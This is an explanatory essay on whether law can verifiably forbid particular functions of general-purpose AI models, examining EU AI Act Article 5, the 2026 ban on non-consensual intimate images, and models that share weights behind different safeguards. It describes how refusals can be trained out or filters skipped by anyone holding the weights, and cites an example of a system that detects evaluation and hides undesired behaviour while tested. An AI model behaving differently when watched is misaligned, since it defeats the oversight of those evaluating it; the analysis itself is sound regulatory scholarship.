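# Can Law Verifiably Prohibit Specific Functions of a General-Purpose AI Model?

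## What does it mean to ban one function of a general-purpose model?

Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) forbid a system from doing one named thing. The AI Act, the European Union's (EU) general AI law, prohibits systems that infer employees' emotions at work, with exceptions. In 2026 the EU also adopted a ban on AI-generated intimate images of real people who have not consented. A function here is any kind of output or action that a law can name.

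Banning one function is simple when a product has only that function. A firm that sells emotion-detection software for offices can withdraw it, and an inspector can confirm that it is gone. A general-purpose model is harder to deal with. The same model may draft contracts, write code, describe photographs and answer medical questions, and many companies build it into their own products. It may also be able to guess an employee's mood from a video call, although nobody designed it to and it contains no mood-guessing part that an engineer could remove. A legislature can still forbid the function, but whether anyone can check that the model lacks it, or that a product blocks access to it, depends on how these models acquire their abilities.

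### Where the abilities come from

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, however its maker puts it on the market (European Commission, *Article 3*). This generality comes from training. A developer of a language model starts with a network whose weights, typically billions of adjustable numbers, encode nothing useful. The training program gives the network a passage of text, has it predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Predicting what a chemist, a programmer or a novelist would write next takes something like their skills, which the weights gradually encode. Image generators learn in a comparable way from captioned pictures.

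Nobody writes a routine for any particular task during this stage, which engineers call pretraining. In ordinary software, a programmer can often find the lines of code behind a feature and delete them. In a neural network, many of the same weights help compute both a recipe and a computer exploit. This makes knowledge hard to remove. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, reports that true removal often requires changing all of a model's weights, which is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful.

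The functions that legislatures name also tend to combine several abilities. To make an intimate image of a real person, a model has to depict a naked body and reproduce a particular face. Medical illustrators need the first ability, and portrait artists need the second. The law prohibits combining them only when consent is missing, and consent is a fact about two people that no setting of the model's weights could encode.

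A model learns to refuse requests after pretraining, when the developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). This teaches it to behave as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. Fine-tuning changes the weights but leaves most of what they already encode in place. In the models that *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) examines, weakening the internal pattern associated with refusal often led them to answer requests they had refused, which suggests that they had been able to answer all along.

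Developers then add safeguards outside the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical report that accompanied their release, describes one arrangement. A small detector, or probe, reads the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text) and screens all traffic for signs of cybersecurity work. Anything it flags goes to a second, separately trained model, and whether the conversation is blocked depends on both results. Written instructions also help. When Anthropic tested the model inside its own chat product, the product's safety instructions improved how it handled harmful requests, with no change to the weights.

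### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

The model is therefore only one part of what a customer uses. EU law also distinguishes models from systems. Under Recital 97 of the Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, models are essential components of AI systems but need something more, such as a user interface, to become systems. The system is the whole product, including its filters, instructions and tools. According to the European Commission, an AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks in several steps, typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

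Responsibility follows the same division. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. If a software company builds a call-centre assistant on Claude and sells it to a bank, Anthropic's Irish subsidiary is the provider of the model in the European Economic Area, the software company is the provider of the assistant, and the bank is its deployer. If the assistant is then used to judge the mood of the bank's staff, no single company controls the whole function. Anthropic controls the weights and its own filters, the software company controls the interface and the instructions, and the bank controls whether to use the assistant on its employees.

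The line between model and system is unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of existing definitions, treats this as a practical problem because regulations such as the AI Act assign separate duties to model providers and system providers. Anthropic's probe is hard to classify because it is not part of the weights but works only by reading what they compute. It is debatable whether an inspector who examines "the model" should also examine the probe.

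### Four states of a forbidden function

When a law forbids a function and a provider reports that its model does not perform it, the report could describe any of four situations. These may look very similar to a user but differ greatly for someone who has the model's weights.

The function may be absent, meaning that the model cannot perform it even after someone with the weights has tried as hard as possible to draw it out, including by retraining, within a stated budget of data and computing power. A user who asks for it gets a wrong answer, a useless picture or an admission of ignorance. The definition needs a budget because a capable model can learn most things with enough data and computing power. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) likewise measures absence by how much training it takes to restore the function. Glarou and Jaggi used medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous,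 filtered it out of the pretraining data and also trained the model against it during pretraining. A model with one billion parameters could still catch up with an unfiltered model, but it needed over 20 times as much medical text to do so as it did after filtering alone.

To a user, a suppressed function looks the same as an erased one. Its basis remains in the weights, but training has made it hard to reach, so the model answers poorly, as if it had never learned the subject. Someone with access to the weights can recover the function much more easily because, as Glarou and Jaggi note, fine-tuning can quickly restore knowledge that a developer trained away after pretraining. Developers often settle for suppression anyway. *SoK* presents it as the more pragmatic aim because full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. The survey uses "suppression" more broadly, to include methods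 that alter only a model's inputs or outputs.

When a model refuses a function, the user usually sees an explicit refusal, often with a reason. The model can do what the user asks, but its developer has trained it to decline. Anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusal out. The developer may not need to, because it can keep a copy that never learned to refuse. Anthropic, for example, mentions a "helpful-only" version of its model, which exists during training and has no safeguards.

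Finally, a function is blocked when the model would perform it but a separate filter or access rule stops it. The user sees an error message or notice, or gets an answer from another model. Someone who has the model's weights can run it without the filter and does not need to modify it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a filter on the developer's servers does not protect against copies running elsewhere.

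A function can be in more than one state at once, since many products put a filter around a model that already refuses. Users can't reliably tell which state they have encountered. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to limit, without telling users, how much the model would help with building advanced AI. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the release, quotes the company's original description, which said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and would use methods such as altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. A customer would have received a worse answer and might well have concluded that the model was not very good at the task. After strong criticism, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours, and flagged requests now pass visibly to an older model. Nothing in the episode suggests that such concealment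 is technically difficult.

### One model, two products

Anthropic's current flagship products show how much the availability of a function depends on the safeguards and access rules around a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products, released on 9 November 2026, as the same underlying model, and they cost the same. Fable is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations that want Mythos apply through a verification programme for security work or for the life sciences. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields.

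Fable and Mythos use the same weights, but the ability to attack software is blocked for ordinary Fable customers and available to approved Mythos customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that on most of the company's own applications, Fable 5.2 requests that trigger the cybersecurity safeguards go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and those that trigger the biology safeguards go to Claude Opus 5. Outside these fields, the two products score almost the same. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards are triggered.

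The September system card for the previous pair, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which also shared identical weights, gives a better idea of what the filter holds back. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off, a set of known crashes in an old version of Firefox and asked it to turn them into working attacks. The test environment lacked some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic published no cybersecurity results for Fable 5.1. The filters fired so consistently on these tests that Fable performed almost identically to Opus 4.8, the model that answered in its place.

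An inspector who tested Fable 5.1 through the ordinary product would thus have learned a good deal about Opus 4.8 but almost nothing about the weights that Fable shares with Mythos. A customer whose request is "blocked" still gets whatever help the older model will give. If a law forbade any help with cyberattacks, switching the customer to an older model would be a weak defence.

Whether a law would prohibit Fable or Mythos depends on what it forbids. A statute that forbade any model capable of writing browser exploits would prohibit both. One that forbade offering that function to the public would permit Fable as long as its filters worked, and might permit Mythos because of the vetting. A statute that forbade only the attack itself would apply to the attacker and permit both products.

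The provider can also change which requests it blocks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In September it let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often work from compiled programs. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to search those too. These are reasonable commercial and safety judgements, but they are about likely users and need not correspond to any boundary inside the model.

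### What makes a claim verifiable

A ban can be law without being verifiable. Once someone has made an unlawful image, a court can punish them without anyone inspecting the model. Verification matters when the law tries to prevent the output by requiring that a model or product either be unable to produce it or keep it from reaching users. To establish that the requirement is met, someone needs a precise claim, a test that could show the claim to be false, and enough access to run the test.

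The claim "Fable cannot write exploits" is too ambiguous to test because it does not specify whether Fable means the weights or the product. The claim is false if it means the weights, as the Mythos results prove. It might be close to true of the product on a given date with a given set of filters, and a tester could try to refute it by getting the product to write an exploit. A usable claim would also have to specify what counts as an exploit and how much effort the tester may spend. A single success would then refute it, but repeated failures are harder to interpret. How far testing can prove that a model lacks a function is a separate question.

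The access a checker needs depends on the claim. A customer account may be enough to check a claim about the product. Checking a claim about the weights requires at least a version of the model without the filters, and checking that a function is absent in the strict sense also requires the ability to retrain the model. Anthropic gives outside evaluators different versions of its models, with training against harmful behaviour, without it, or both. But even generous access does not amount to verification. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, and stated in the system card that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies. METR also used information that it could not disclose, so an outsider cannot fully retrace its reasoning. The assessment is useful evidence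 about what the model can do, but a regulator would need something else to determine whether a provider had met a legal limit.

Whether law can verifiably prohibit a function of a general-purpose model depends on exactly what the law forbids, what the available evidence can show about that, and which later changes to the model or the product around it would invalidate those findings.

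## What do the EU AI Act's original prohibitions forbid?

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU forbids outright. Its eight original entries have applied since 2 February 2025. Each combines an act by a company or authority, something the AI system does, and a purpose or effect. Some also include a setting or an exception. A practice breaches an entry only if all the entry's elements are present. The table below breaks down the enacted text, as reproduced in *EU AI Act* (2024) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

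The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the fullest guide to these entries and works through dozens of examples. The Commission approved the draft on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Most entries forbid placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service, or using it. "Placing on the market" means first supplying a system in the EU in the course of business, whether free or paid, including through online access. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either to a deployer or within the provider's own organisation. The Act does not define "use", but the Commission reads it broadly to include misuse that the provider could not have foreseen.

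| Practice | Forbidden acts | What the system does | Purpose or effect | Setting | Exceptions in Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Manipulation | Market, service, use | Deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Distorting behaviour by impairing informed decisions, with significant harm caused or reasonably likely | Any | None |
| (b) Exploiting vulnerability | Market, service, use | Exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Distorting behaviour, with significant harm caused or reasonably likely | Any | None |
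| (c) Social scoring | Market, service, use | Rates or classifies people over time by social behaviour or personal characteristics | Unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate | Any | None |
| (d) Crime prediction | Market, service for this purpose, use | Assesses a person solely by profiling or personality traits | Predicting whether the person will commit an offence | Any | Support for a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts about a crime |
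| (e) Face scraping | Market, service for this purpose, use | Gathers facial images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV | Creating or expanding a facial recognition database | Any | None |
| (f) Emotion inference | Market, service for this purpose, use | Infers a person's emotions | None beyond the inference | Workplaces and education | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) Biometric categorisation | Market, service for this purpose, use | Sorts individuals by biometric data, such as face or voice | Inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Any | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets; categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
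| (h) Live biometric identification | Use only | Identifies people remotely in real time | Law enforcement | Publicly accessible spaces | Strictly necessary searches for certain victims, missing people or serious suspects; prevention of imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks |

Article 2's exemptions from the Act include systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and research on systems or models before they reach the market. A laboratory may therefore build and study a manipulative chatbot without breaching Article 5, as long as it does not release the chatbot.

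### The same ability, lawful and unlawful

Whether the Act prohibits emotion inference depends on the setting. In the European Commission's examples, a call centre may use voice analysis to detect anger in its customers but not in its employees, even though both may be on the same call and the same software may be able to analyse either voice. The call centre may, however, analyse its employees' emotions for personal training if the results do not reach human resources or affect anyone's position. A language-learning app that infers emotions is lawful when someone chooses to use it at home, but Article 5 prohibits its use when a school requires it. Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and attaches other duties to it.

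The Commission also reads entry (f) as limited to biometric data. The entry does not state that limit, so the Commission takes it from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system". On this reading, the ban covers judging someone's mood from their typing rhythm but not from the content of their emails. Counting a newsreader's smiles is lawful, but concluding that the newsreader is happy counts as emotion recognition. Detecting a driver's fatigue does not count, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state.

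The Court of Justice could reject the biometric limit, which makes the prohibition narrower than its wording. The Commission generally holds that the prohibitions should be read narrowly because they carry the highest fines. However, it reads "emotions" and "workplace" broadly, and counts job applicants as being in the workplace.

For several other entries too, examining the model alone could not settle whether the prohibition applies. Article 5 does not forbid sorting people by skin or eye colour, according to the Commission, but it does forbid a system that claims to deduce their race from their voice. Scraping faces from the web to train a generator of fictitious people falls outside entry (e), because the generator does not recognise anyone. A social score that is lawful in one context can become unlawful when someone later uses it to treat a person badly in an unrelated one.

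### Intended purpose

Under the Act, a product's purpose usually depends on what its provider has written about it. Article 3 defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended" by its provider, in a given context and under given conditions. The evidence for this purpose is the provider's instructions, promotional or sales material, and technical documentation. Article 3 separately defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

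Entries (d) to (g) forbid putting a system into service only when it is done "for this specific purpose". Recital 44 in the Act's explanatory preamble (as published by the data protection firm DATUREX) likewise describes the emotion ban as covering systems "intended to be used" to detect emotional states at work or in education.

An inspector can check a system's intended purpose fairly easily because most of the evidence is in documents, but the provider writes those documents. If a company advertises its assistant for drafting, coding and summarising meetings, reading moods is not part of its intended purpose, however good the assistant is at it. The European Commission recognises this problem in the case of manipulation. It distinguishes a system's manipulative "objective" from its intended purpose because providers seldom disclose such an objective in their documentation, and it accepts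 that a system can pursue a manipulative objective that nobody gave it.

Article 5 also refers only to AI systems, not to models. The Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, directly or as part of other systems. On this wording, a company that supplies only a model's weights has not placed a prohibited system on the market, but another company might do so by adding an interface and selling the result for a forbidden purpose. An open-source licence would not protect the second company, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

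### What the Commission expects of general-purpose providers

The prohibitions apply to general-purpose systems as well as single-task ones. According to the European Commission, providers have a responsibility not to market systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. It expects them to take "effective and verifiable measures", where feasible and proportionate, to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable harmful behaviour and misuse. It also expects them to exclude prohibited uses in their terms and explain the limits in their instructions.

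The guidelines therefore call for verifiability only of the safeguards. A provider could meet this expectation by showing that it had installed a filter that worked acceptably well, without proving that the model lacked the forbidden function. The passage does not specify who should verify the safeguards, what test they should use or how often a safeguard may fail. Article 5 contains no such requirement, so a regulator could not rely on the guidelines' wording alone to establish a breach.

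The Commission suggests measures such as safer design, technical safeguards and user controls for a chatbot that might manipulate its users. It expects less of providers where a prohibition depends on a very specific purpose, as in entries (d) to (h). In its example, the provider of a general-purpose system that can infer emotions may not know whether a customer is using the system at work, or whether a medical or safety exception applies. The provider may therefore have to rely mainly on its terms of use and instructions, and act if it learns that a deployer is misusing the system. Monitoring may be appropriate in some cases, but it should not become general surveillance of customers.

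In these cases, the "verifiable" measure may be little more than a contract clause. An inspector can confirm in a few minutes that the clause exists, but can learn almost nothing from it about what customers do. The Commission's assumption that providers lack context is also weaker for a cloud assistant than for software running on a customer's own computers. A manager who asks an assistant about "my team" has supplied the context in the request. The Commission partly allows for this by noting that a provider may become aware of misuse if it runs the platform itself and carries out checks.

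### A manager asks about a team's mood

Suppose a company subscribes to a general-purpose assistant that accepts video. A manager uploads recordings of the weekly team call and asks which employees seem angry or disengaged. The assistant names two people. The provider advertises the assistant for summaries and translation, and its terms forbid emotion recognition at work.

The company breaches the Act as the deployer. In an almost identical example, the European Commission treats inferring emotions from the voices and images in a hybrid team's video calls as prohibited, even if the aim is to prevent conflict. The provider's terms do not protect the company, because the ban on use applies to employers whatever their contracts allow. The manager is not personally the deployer if acting within the company's procedures and under its control. The company could not easily claim an exception either,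 because the Commission excludes general monitoring of stress and even the detection of burnout from "medical reasons", and limits "safety reasons" to protecting life and health.

The provider probably does not breach Article 5 on these facts. Its position would be much worse if its sales page promised reports on team morale, because inferring emotions at work would then be part of the system's intended purpose. It would also be worse if the provider learned what this customer was doing and did nothing, although the Commission does not say that such inaction would itself infringe Article 5. Article 5 would be even harder to apply to a separate company that supplied the underlying model, because that company supplied a model rather than a system.

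To prove the case against the employer, a regulator would need to show that the assistant analysed employees' faces or voices, that it attributed an emotion to a particular person, that this happened in connection with work and that no exception applied. The recording, the manager's request and the assistant's answer would probably be enough evidence, so the regulator would not need to inspect the model's weights. These records might still be in the company's account history or the provider's logs, and an employee who suspected the practice could complain to the authorities.

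Whether the ban applies could still depend on the type of data. If the manager had pasted in a transcript instead of uploading the video, the request would fall outside the ban under the Commission's reading, even if the assistant named the same two people. With a video, the company might argue that the assistant relied on what people said and not on their faces or voices. The answer "Jonas seems frustrated" fits either explanation, and the assistant's own account of how it reached that answer might not be reliable. The regulator's case would be much easier to prove if the request mentioned tone of voice or facial expressions.

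The model's skill at recognising emotions has little effect on whether the ban is breached. An employer probably could not defend itself by showing that the assistant guessed badly, because Recital 44 gives the limited reliability of emotion recognition as one reason for the ban. A very accurate assistant does not breach the ban if nobody sells or uses it for the banned purpose. If the assistant had refused and the manager had given up, there would probably be no breach, since Article 5 does not mention attempts.

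### Fines and enforcement

A breach of Article 5 carries the Act's highest fines. According to the European Commission, the maximum is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. These limits apply to deployers as well as providers, so the employer in the example could be fined. The maximum for EU institutions is €1.5 million, and each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies.

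There is little sign that anyone has yet paid such a fine. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, which dates from before August 2026, mentions no formal enforcement actions over prohibited practices. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the source is a wiki, and it would not show any later cases. Without known decisions, the Commission's examples remain largely untested. The original prohibitions are still in force. The 2026 amendments added others that apply from 2 December 2026 but did not suspend or postpone the existing ones, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

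### Are these bans on uses?

A common summary of Article 5 is that it bans uses of AI, not the technology itself. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the targets slightly differently, as "uses or practices of technology that pose unacceptable risk". The common summary fits live biometric identification best, because entry (h) forbids only the use. A company may sell the equipment even though the police may use it only in narrow circumstances. The summary also fits the ban on emotion recognition fairly well, since the same classifier may be lawful in a shop but unlawful in the staff room.

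Seven of the eight prohibitions forbid placing a system on the market as well as using it. A firm that sells software for monitoring office workers' emotions can therefore break the law before any customer uses it. "Practices" describes these prohibitions better than "uses" because it includes selling. The firm could still offer the same classifier for market research, so the ban applies to a product with a particular purpose.

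The summary is least accurate for manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, because a system's behaviour can put its provider in breach even if nobody intended that behaviour. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise dangerously, without rest or water. The Commission considers the provider in breach if the chatbot is capable of seriously distorting users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way and the provider has not taken appropriate measures to prevent this, even if no user has been hurt. The provider's documents would be poor evidence in such a case, so a regulator would have to test the chatbot or study how it affects people.

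Compliance with entry (a) could be difficult to verify. The Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour during the evaluation and resumes it afterwards. Entry (a) may prohibit such a system if significant harm is reasonably likely, but a clean test result would be weak evidence that the provider had complied.

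Even entry (a) does not ban an ability itself. The Commission does not regard incidental manipulation as purposeful if the provider has taken appropriate precautions, so one product could be legal and another illegal because of their safeguards, even if both are built on the same model.

A footnote in the guidelines' section on emotions comes closest to banning an ability. It extends "AI system to infer emotions" to technology that is "capable of inferring emotions" when a provider places it on the market. The prohibition still applies only in workplaces and educational settings, even though the footnote, read alone, might seem to cover every assistant that can interpret a face. The Commission's own example of a general-purpose system also implies that a provider may sell one with this ability if it excludes the prohibited use. A court would have to decide how much weight to give the footnote,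 which has little support in the text of Article 5.

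## What does the EU's 2026 ban on AI-made intimate images require?

The two newest prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act address what an AI system can do. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, mostly simplifies the Act and postpones some of its deadlines, but it also adds these prohibitions as points (ba) and (bb). Point (ba) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person who has not consented. Point (bb) concerns systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

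A new paragraph 1a narrows these prohibitions. A company may sell a general-purpose system that can make the forbidden material, as long as the system has good enough safeguards. Whether anyone can verify compliance therefore depends largely on what "good enough" means.

### From the Grok scandal to a ban

Nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, had spread for years before the EU banned them. Even children can operate them, Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. But the scandal that drew the most public attention involved a general-purpose product, Grok, the chatbot inside the social network X. Grok gained a picture-editing feature in late December 2025, and an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls followed on X, according to Seck and Maier (2026) in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*.

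Regulators almost immediately opened investigations into X under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation. In February 2026, 61 privacy authorities from around the world issued a joint statement. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reports that the authorities were particularly worried about image and video generators built into widely accessible social media platforms.

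Existing EU law did not cover every such tool. Seck and Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, an advocacy group, explain that the Digital Services Act can require X to manage the risks Grok creates but may not cover a separate nudification app. The AI Act required deepfakes to be labelled, which does not stop people from making them. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the amendments, told Euronews (2026) that people perceived a "lacuna in the law" and saw the omnibus as an opportunity to address it.

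Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each proposed a ban. Parliament's March 2026 version exempted systems with "effective safety measures preventing users from creating such images", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), and companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems.

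The ban is conditional for general-purpose image generators. A statement in *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the June vote, hailed "an outright ban on AI nudification apps", which fairly describes how the law treats apps made for that purpose.

### Which material the ban covers

Point (ba) covers images, video, audio and similar material that realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show that person in sexually explicit activity. Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". It must also relate to the particular generation or manipulation, so agreeing to pose for a photograph is not consent to an AI-made alteration of it.

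Under Recital 12, a depiction is "realistic" if the face, voice or body looks or sounds credible, even if the setting is absurd and the likeness is imperfect. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or material that does not depict an identifiable person. Paragraph 1b also excludes edits to existing intimate material, such as a contrast adjustment, if they neither expose more of the person nor change the nature of the sexual activity.

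These limits leave out some of the images that caused the scandal. Seck and Maier pointed out in March that many of the Grok images, such as those of women in bikinis, would not necessarily fall under the proposals. Recital 12 of the final text expressly excludes realistic, partially nude depictions that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity.

Point (bb) applies regardless of consent and takes its definition of the forbidden material from a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. Its only exception is for people with a legal defence for handling such material, who can include police investigators and people who test a system's compliance.

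Neither an inspector nor a filter can always classify an image under point (ba) from the image alone. A consensual image and an unlawful one may be identical, and the victim's colleagues may recognise a face that an inspector would not.

### The test for providers

Under paragraph 1a, a provider breaches the ban if the system's intended purpose is to generate the forbidden material. As with the original prohibitions, the main evidence is the provider's own documents.

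If the material is not the intended purpose, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable.
2. The output is reproducible.
3. Obtaining it does not require significant technical modification.
4. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

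A general-purpose system that cannot produce the material in a foreseeable and reproducible way therefore needs no safeguards under this test. If the system can produce the material, its provider can still comply by having adequate safeguards, so the law does not require the function to be absent.

The word "reproducible" presumably protects a provider whose system produces one result that nobody can obtain again. The regulation does not say how often a result must recur, or whether a tester should look for it with the safeguards on or off. If they are on, a very good filter would make the output impossible to reproduce, and the regulator would never assess whether the safeguards are adequate. It makes more sense to ask first what the system could do without its safeguards and then whether the safeguards are adequate. However, the reference to "user-facing functionalities" suggests that the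 product as customers receive it also matters to the first question.

According to Köver, the ban applies to general image generators and chatbots only in the part of the system that generates the forbidden content. That part is easy to identify if a company has added a separate undressing feature to an otherwise ordinary photo app. A general-purpose model has no such part, but paragraph 1a does not require the provider to find or remove one.

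### What "reasonable and adequate" means

Recital 12 states that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images, video and audio. It then lists measures that could count as safeguards:

- data cleaning, which removes unsuitable material from the training data
- refusal training
- safe prompt design and output controls
- guardrails that check prompts while the system is running
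- content classification and filtering
- restrictions on use
- detection of abuse
- notice and action mechanisms, through which people can report material and have the provider act on it

ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* describes the recital's measures as examples, not a universal checklist. Only data cleaning could make the function absent in the strict sense, and it might not succeed, because a model can combine faces and anatomy that it learned from separate images. Refusal training and filters prevent the function from being used but don't remove it, and a reporting mechanism helps only after someone has noticed misuse. The European Parliament and Council thus wrote a law that tests safeguards, and many systems that comply with it can be expected to retain the ability to make these images.

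The measures must be reasonable for the specific system. To be adequate, they must also match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce in each specific case the likelihood" of the forbidden output. The provider must account for known misuse and for foreseeable ways to get around its safeguards without significant technical modification.

The first condition is comparative. If leading image editors stopped nearly all forbidden requests and one rival stopped only half, the difference would be strong evidence against the rival. But a provider could not defend a poor filter merely by showing that everyone else's was equally poor, because the second condition would still apply. As other filters improve, an unchanged safeguard that was adequate when the ban began may fall behind a year later.

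The second condition is harder to reconcile with Article 5, which refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. Suppose users of a popular service ask for forbidden images a million times a month and the filter stops 99.9% of the attempts. The service still produces 1,000 unlawful images a month. Many people would say that this filter "sufficiently reduces" the likelihood of such images, though few victims would agree that it "reliably prevents" the harm. Repeated attempts also raise a user's chance of success. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance, someone who tried 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one image, although measured filters do not fail so evenly.

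A court could reconcile the two phrases by treating reliable prevention as the purpose of the safeguards and "reasonable and adequate" as the standard the provider has to meet. Recital 14 supports this reading because it justifies the ban as a proportionate limit on free expression and business partly on the ground that providers of systems not intended for the forbidden material need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures. But a recital can only help a court interpret an article, not override it, so a victim could argue that 1,000 images a month is not reliable prevention, regardless of the recital. The more lenient reading seems more likely to prevail, since lawmakers adopted the article and the recital together and requiring perfect filters would come close to banning the capability they meant to allow.

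The phrase "in each specific case" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a regulator should judge each system separately, which would make a good average success rate relevant. It could also mean each situation in which someone tries to misuse the system. A filter that worked well in English but badly in Estonian might then be inadequate, even if its overall success rate were high.

"Demonstrably" is the most useful word in the recital for an inspector because it implies that there must be evidence beyond a provider's assurance. But neither the recital nor the new paragraphs of Article 5 specify a test, a maximum failure rate or how hard a tester should try. Two competent testers could therefore accurately report different failure rates for the same filter.

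### The test for deployers

A deployer breaches the ban if it uses a system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating" the forbidden material. Under recital 12, it makes no difference whether the deployer chose a system with no safeguards, got around a system's safeguards or misused a system that was lawful to sell.

A deployer does not breach the ban by using a poorly protected system for lawful work. For example, an advertising agency may use an image editor whose provider should have installed better filters, as long as it does not make the forbidden material with it. A deployer also does not breach the ban by generating such material accidentally. If the editor unexpectedly produced an intimate image of a person modelling clothes for an advertisement, the agency would not be in breach, although the provider might be.

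The request and the surrounding messages will often be the best evidence of purpose. A regulator could use them to prove such a case without examining the model's weights, as it could when a manager asks an AI assistant about employees' moods.

The deployer test leaves a large gap, however, because private users are not deployers. This part of the ban doesn't cover a teenager who makes an intimate image of a classmate at home, and most of the people who misused Grok were presumably private users too. Other laws may apply to them. Seck and Maier note that many member states already outlaw such images, and that from 2027 an EU directive on violence against women will require all member states to criminalise making them and then making them public. When the users are private individuals, the AI Act itself mainly targets the provider.

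### How the test applies to three products

A nudification app that advertises fake nudes of real people fails at the first step. Its name, sales page and instructions reveal its intended purpose, so nobody needs to measure its capabilities. Claiming to serve only people who consent, and perhaps making users tick a box to confirm this, would probably not help the operator. Under Recital 12, providers of systems intended for intimate material are expected to distribute them in a way that enables "reliable collection and demonstration of consent of the depicted person". A box ticked by the person who uploads a photograph does not collect consent from the person in it.

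The operator could rename the product an "outfit editor" and remove the incriminating advertisements. A regulator would then have to use the second route and show that the output was foreseeable and reproducible, and that the safeguards were inadequate. For an app with no filters, a few tests with consenting volunteers might be enough. Finding the operator could be harder than proving the breach, because Köver points out that such businesses can continue in obscure parts of the internet.

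Suppose a company runs a general-purpose image editor on its own servers and blocks requests for intimate images. The editor is not intended to make forbidden material, but after the Grok episode the company could hardly claim that such misuse was unforeseeable. The outcome would depend on its safeguards. Köver reports that OpenAI and Google already block prompts that ask for a person to appear nude or in a sexual act, although users can get around them.

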